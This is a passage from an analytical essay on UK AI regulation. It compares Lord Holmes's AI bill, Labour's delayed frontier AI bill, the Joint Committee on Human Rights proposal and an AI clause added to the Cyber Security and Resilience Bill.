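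Lord Markham, the last Conservative to speak before the minister, thought one regulator could not possibly cover health, defence, education and everything else AI affects. His objection applies to a single regulator that replaces the others, but Holmes's Authority would not replace them. Markham added that he did not know what the government's approach was.

### Baroness Lloyd's reply

Lloyd told peers that the government believed "most AI systems" should be regulated at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology. In January the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. A planned "regulating for growth" bill would let businesses across the economy test new products in sandboxes, which clause 3 of Holmes's bill also proposes.

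For advanced models, she relied on the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards after its findings. This is evidence that voluntary testing can work, but the institute has no power to compel a company that refuses, as another peer pointed out in July. Lloyd gave no date for the consultation on AI regulation that Alexander had asked about.

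Harper asked why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate. Lloyd answered that regulators know their sectors well, and that some existing laws, such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law, already apply to AI across sectors.

These are reasons for regulating at the point of use, but they do not explain why Labour changed its mind, because all of them were just as true in 2024. They also have little bearing on Labour's original promise, which was to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. A financial regulator's knowledge of banking is not much help with that. Harper had called the promise a commitment to a "cross-sector approach". Watson had put the question more accurately earlier in the debate, but Lloyd did not answer him either.

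### Fields with no competent regulator

Holmes then pressed his two objections, that some fields have no competent regulator and that treatment varies between sectors. Lloyd answered only the second, saying that the regulator "for whichever market we are talking about" was well placed to apply its own objectives. Her full reply, in Westminster Brief, does not address markets that have no regulator.

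No regulator has the job of overseeing recruitment, Holmes's usual example. Lloyd's argument from expertise is persuasive for medicines or banking, where the expertise exists, but not for recruitment.

Holmes tried again on 16 July, asking whether an AI bill would close the gaps in accountability and transparency that a sector-by-sector approach creates. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the government would "always look at whether there are regulatory or legislative gaps" and act if it needed to. The minister thus accepted that gaps may exist but left the government to look for them, whereas Holmes wanted to give a public body a legal duty to do so.

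Two months later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, agreed with him on this point. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that the resulting gaps will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. In the announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, the MP Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement", which would be a much stronger body than Holmes's Authority.

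### Lawyers and the creative industries

Law firms mostly treated the bill as something for clients to watch. Eight days after the first version appeared, Brown (2023), in *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, cautioned that most private members' bills do not pass. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) led a monthly round-up with the bill's return, and Wiggin repeated Holmes's warning about firms following EU law. Clyde & Co wrote in March 2025 that discussion of UK regulation was "gathering momentum" after the relaunch, which was too hopeful as a forecast for the bill.

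Holmes said he had met 25 organisations representing tens of thousands of creative workers, who wanted to take part in AI's development if developers asked for consent and paid them. He quoted Dan Guthrie, head of the Alliance for Intellectual Property, who found it extraordinary that hugely valuable companies took creators' work without payment while fiercely defending their own intellectual property.

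In the 2024 debate, Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher with a background in the visual arts, cited a survey by DACS, a copyright society for artists. Of the 1,000 artists and artists' representatives who responded, 74% were concerned about AI developers using their work to train models, and 89% wanted more regulation of AI. The second figure measures support for regulation in general, not for this bill. Freyberg welcomed the bill's consent requirement, but said artists would have liked a specific clause obliging developers to pay.

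By June 2026 Lord Black of Brentwood, who chairs the News Media Association, was asking for less. He wanted companies to disclose the identity and purpose of their crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites, so that publishers could enforce the copyright they already had. He said this fell "well short of proper regulation", but the government had put off even that.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute survey

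Supporters of a cross-sector bill often cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI and argues for stronger regulation. Holmes's one-page case for a bill quoted the institute's judgement that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". In the June debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

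That figure comes from a nationally representative poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. The institute released the results that December, a day after the technology minister in effect dismissed an overarching AI bill, according to Hersey (2025). CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports the result in the same terms as Clement-Jones. In *Great (public) expectations*, the institute's associate director, Parker (2025), writes that 89% said independent regulation of AI was important and 1% thought it not at all important. Parker's description differs slightly from the other two, and it is easier to call independent regulation important than to back a particular new body.

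Parker reports that 89% of respondents to the same poll agreed AI products should not be rolled out until proven safe, "even if this slows things down". According to Clement-Jones, 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries even if that meant lighter rules, while 48% disagreed.

With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 89% figure is less than two percentage points. The figure is good evidence that the public wants independent oversight of AI, but the question was about a regulator with enforcement powers. Holmes's bill does not itself give the AI Authority these powers and would leave penalties to later regulations.

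## The AI bill that Labour promised

Labour welcomed the principles of Holmes's bill in 2024 but was planning a different law of its own. Its election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, the government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, and it did not name an AI bill among those planned for the session. Two months earlier, Lord Leong had told peers that Labour would act urgently.

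Ministers never published a draft, so their remarks are the main guide to what the bill would have done. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give more independence to what is now the AI Security Institute. A law like that would regulate a few companies as they develop AI, but would not affect an employer that bought a screening tool or a café owner with a chatbot.

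### Holmes's questions in 2025

Holmes kept asking ministers when this bill would arrive, and their answers became vaguer over the year. On 10 February 2025, three weeks before he reintroduced his own bill, he asked about plans to legislate that year on intellectual property, automated decisions and data labelling. Lord Vallance replied that the government was developing proposals on the most powerful systems, as its manifesto had said. He pointed to a separate consultation on copyright and a data bill that already covered decisions made solely by machines, but did not mention labelling (Parallel Parliament, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025).

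The government intended to consult the public before introducing its AI bill. In April Vallance said the consultation would start later that year, and on 5 June he said he hoped to launch it "before the end of the year". Two days later the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year because they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Covering copyright would have brought it closer to Holmes's bill, which has a clause on training data.

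On 21 July Holmes asked when the government would publish its consultation and when a bill would follow. Vallance said only that the government would update Parliament "in due course". Holmes said he had been hoping to read the consultation over the summer.

Holmes also asked how the government would keep its approach consistent with "no guiding mind", and what would happen in fields such as recruitment that have no competent regulator. Vallance repeated that existing regulators were the experts and that the government was helping them to work together, but he didn't say who would help a rejected job applicant. He did accept that some aspects of AI "need to be looked at across AI generally", and said this was why the government was consulting on legislation. In April he had said the consultation was about the newest models, so by July it was less clear whether the bill would be limited to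 them.

Holmes tried again on 3 September, asking if the consultation paper would appear that month. Vallance could confirm only that "it will not be September".

By 17 November Baroness Lloyd was answering for the government. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), she told Holmes that the government did not speculate about future sessions and that she could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill". In June Vallance had said the government was committed to bringing forward AI legislation. Lloyd said it was committed to making sure that the UK "and its laws" were ready for AI, which a government could do without an AI bill. Holmes replied that Labour had adopted the Conservatives' "wait and see" policy. He was right about the timing, although the Conservatives had never promised a bill in the way Labour had.

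### What ministers offered instead

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. In the Lords debate three weeks later, Lloyd pointed instead to the letters to 19 regulators and to the regulating for growth bill, with its sandboxes.

Neither measure would put a duty on the developer of a powerful model, but both overlap with the less demanding parts of Holmes's bill. His AI Authority would have to ensure that regulators took account of AI, which the letters ask them to do, and clause 3 would require it to set up sandboxes. Instead of its own bill, the government was offering part of what Holmes had proposed, without the Authority to keep checking for gaps.

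The May speech did confirm that another government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would carry over from the previous session, as Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes. That bill would strengthen the security rules for essential services such as energy and drinking water. Holmes's second bill had fallen two weeks before the speech. The cyber bill later became the closest the government had come to regulating AI companies.

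### A new prime minister

By late July 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and was breaking up DSIT. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers used an urgent question to press the new government on its funding and strategy for AI and science. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now worked from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and attended cabinet.

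The reorganisation gave AI a higher status in government but did not revive the bill. In September the Guardian reported that work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed. A month later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Ministers had been "refining" their proposals since at least April 2025, so this disagreement probably predated the new government.

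Narayan set out the government's position in a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) argued that the state needed its own expertise because it could not rely on AI companies alone to judge the dangers of their products. He announced plans for responding to serious harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He also said ministers were considering how to strengthen the cyber bill against attacks that use AI and loss of control over AI systems. Lord Vallance would chair an AI Taskforce reporting to the prime minister.

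The statement does not mention an AI bill. Baroness Twycross made the same statement in the Lords, where in 2024 she had promised that a Labour government would not delay.

On testing, Narayan wrote that the government had been working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had included a gathering of developers hosted by the King in Scotland, and the AI Security Institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The arrangement was working in October 2026, but ministers had to negotiate for access that the promised bill was supposed to guarantee, and a company could still refuse.

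In a speech the same day, Narayan argued against relying on legislation alone. Early laws to protect children in factories achieved little, he said, until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833 with the means to enforce them. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" while building up the state's technical expertise. He is right that a law without inspectors is weak, but the factory inspectors' powers, including the power to enter a mill against the owner's wishes, came from an Act of Parliament. The AI Security Institute has experts but lacks such powers, so his example is a better argument for the promised bill than for doing without it.

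He also warned that companies and researchers openly release increasingly capable models, so no country can isolate itself from them. This objection is stronger, because a UK testing law could bind a developer that wanted to do business in Britain but would do little about a model that anyone could already download.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The cyber bill, which began in the Commons in November 2025, amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which apply to operators of essential services and some digital companies. It was not designed to regulate AI developers. MPs finished with it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee began examining it on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

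Peers had started trying to add AI to the bill over the summer. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether it covered chatbots. Lord Clement-Jones wanted to let ministers order data centres or widely used AI systems to be shut down in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Under his proposal, set out in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and practise using it. Those who failed to prepare could face up to two years in prison. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

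None of the amendments on that list, which runs to 14 August, is in Holmes's name. By early September he had signed one of Clement-Jones's, which would make ministers report on how the legislation was working every three years instead of every five. That amendment, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), does not concern AI in particular. The same list refers to a new clause from Clement-Jones that goes much further, giving the AI Security Institute "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". This would have done much of what Labour's own bill was meant to do.

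Lloyd had also tabled government amendments that would let ministers order an essential service, on national security grounds, to stop using a supplier's products, wherever the supplier was based. The wording is broad enough to cover an AI model, but the order would bind the service using the model, not the developer.

The government proposed its AI clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. The clause was meant to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

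Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a much bigger bill, which would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and punish those that did not comply. The bill would cover foreign developers through their customers. If an energy company relied on an AI model, for example, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" to an essential service.

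The two accounts are compatible, since a government that wants to understand incidents may well need powers to inspect and test. But Smith was arguing against the clause, and whether a particular developer counted as a critical supplier would depend on later regulations and on how regulators applied the bill.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair. The clause arrived at the last stage at which the Lords normally makes substantial changes, with a debate expected on 26 October. MPs had passed the bill four months earlier, so they could consider the clause only as a Lords amendment, and debates on those are usually short.

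The argument that regulation would slow model releases is less convincing. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure fits the argument. But the UK had no AI law at the time, so its 7% must have other causes, and it's hard to tell how much a clause about essential services would add.

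Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not be the bill that Labour promised. It would apply to a model because an essential service depended on it, whatever the model's capabilities. It might cover a modest open model inside a power company's control system, yet might not cover a far more dangerous model until an essential service adopted it. The promised bill was meant to deal with the more dangerous model earlier, while its developer was still deciding whether to release it.

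### The Joint Committee's proposal

On 14 September 2026, a month before the clause appeared, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its inquiry had lasted more than a year, with ten evidence sessions and over 70 written submissions. The committee wanted the government to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, with "strong sanctions" for organisations that damage people's rights. Its report also discusses requiring advance approval for high-risk activities.

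The main difference between the proposed regulator and Holmes's AI Authority is that the regulator could act against a company. The Authority would look for gaps, accredit auditors and encourage regulators to agree, but it would depend on ministers to make rules and create penalties. If it found that an employer's screening tool was rejecting women, it could report the problem but could not act against the employer. The committee wanted a regulator that could enforce the law against those responsible. It was also concerned with people's right to an effective remedy, which is where Holmes's bill is weakest.

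The committee also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often know less about the risks and have less money to deal with them. It wanted the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. Holmes's bill, by contrast, would give the developer and the user of a screening tool much the same duties on officers and audits, and would not stop the developer from shifting liability to the user by contract.

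Narayan did not mention the committee or its proposals in his statement four weeks later. His promise to legislate "wherever necessary" allows for an AI bill but doesn't commit the government to one, let alone to a single regulator, which Labour ministers had been arguing against since 2025.

### Four proposals compared

| | Holmes's bill | Labour's promised bill | Cyber bill clause, as proposed in October 2026 | Joint Committee's proposal |
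|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Every business that develops, deploys or uses AI, and anyone who trains it | The few companies developing the most powerful models | Essential services and their suppliers, possibly including AI developers | Developers and users, according to who can best prevent harm |
| At what point | Development and use, with no check required before release | Development | Mainly once an essential service relies on the AI | Development and use |
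| By whom | Existing regulators, coordinated by an AI Authority | Never settled, though Kyle wanted a more independent AI Security Institute | The government, alongside the bill's sector regulators | A new AI regulator |
| With what powers | Coordination, reviews and accredited audits, with fines only if ministers add them | Binding requirements, probably including testing | Inspection, testing and penalties, on Smith's account | Bans on some uses and strong sanctions |
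| How much is left to ministers | Nearly everything | Unknown, since they published no draft | Much of the detail | Depends on the bill they write |

Holmes's bill could have partly replaced Labour's. Both would have put duties on the companies that train frontier models. A willing government could have used the powers in Holmes's bill to add stricter audits and model testing. This would have been quicker than starting a new bill, and Labour already had the text when it took office. But those powers probably would not have let the government block the release of a model that failed its tests, and that is the case in which a law on frontier AI matters most.

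Holmes came closer to that kind of law in an amendment than in his own bill. Early in 2025 he proposed amending the government's data bill to require a review of standards for large language models. The review would have considered whether a model should have to meet a minimum standard before its developer could sell it in the UK. The amendment would not itself have set a standard, but a mandatory one could keep an unsafe model off the market, which nothing in his AI bill would do directly.

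Even if the government had kept its 2024 promise in full, Labour's bill would not have replaced Holmes's for most of the people he had in mind. Holmes had asked about recruitment, and testing a frontier model for its ability to help with cyberattacks would not tell a job applicant why a screening tool had rejected her, or a benefit claimant how to appeal. The screening tool might not use a frontier model at all.
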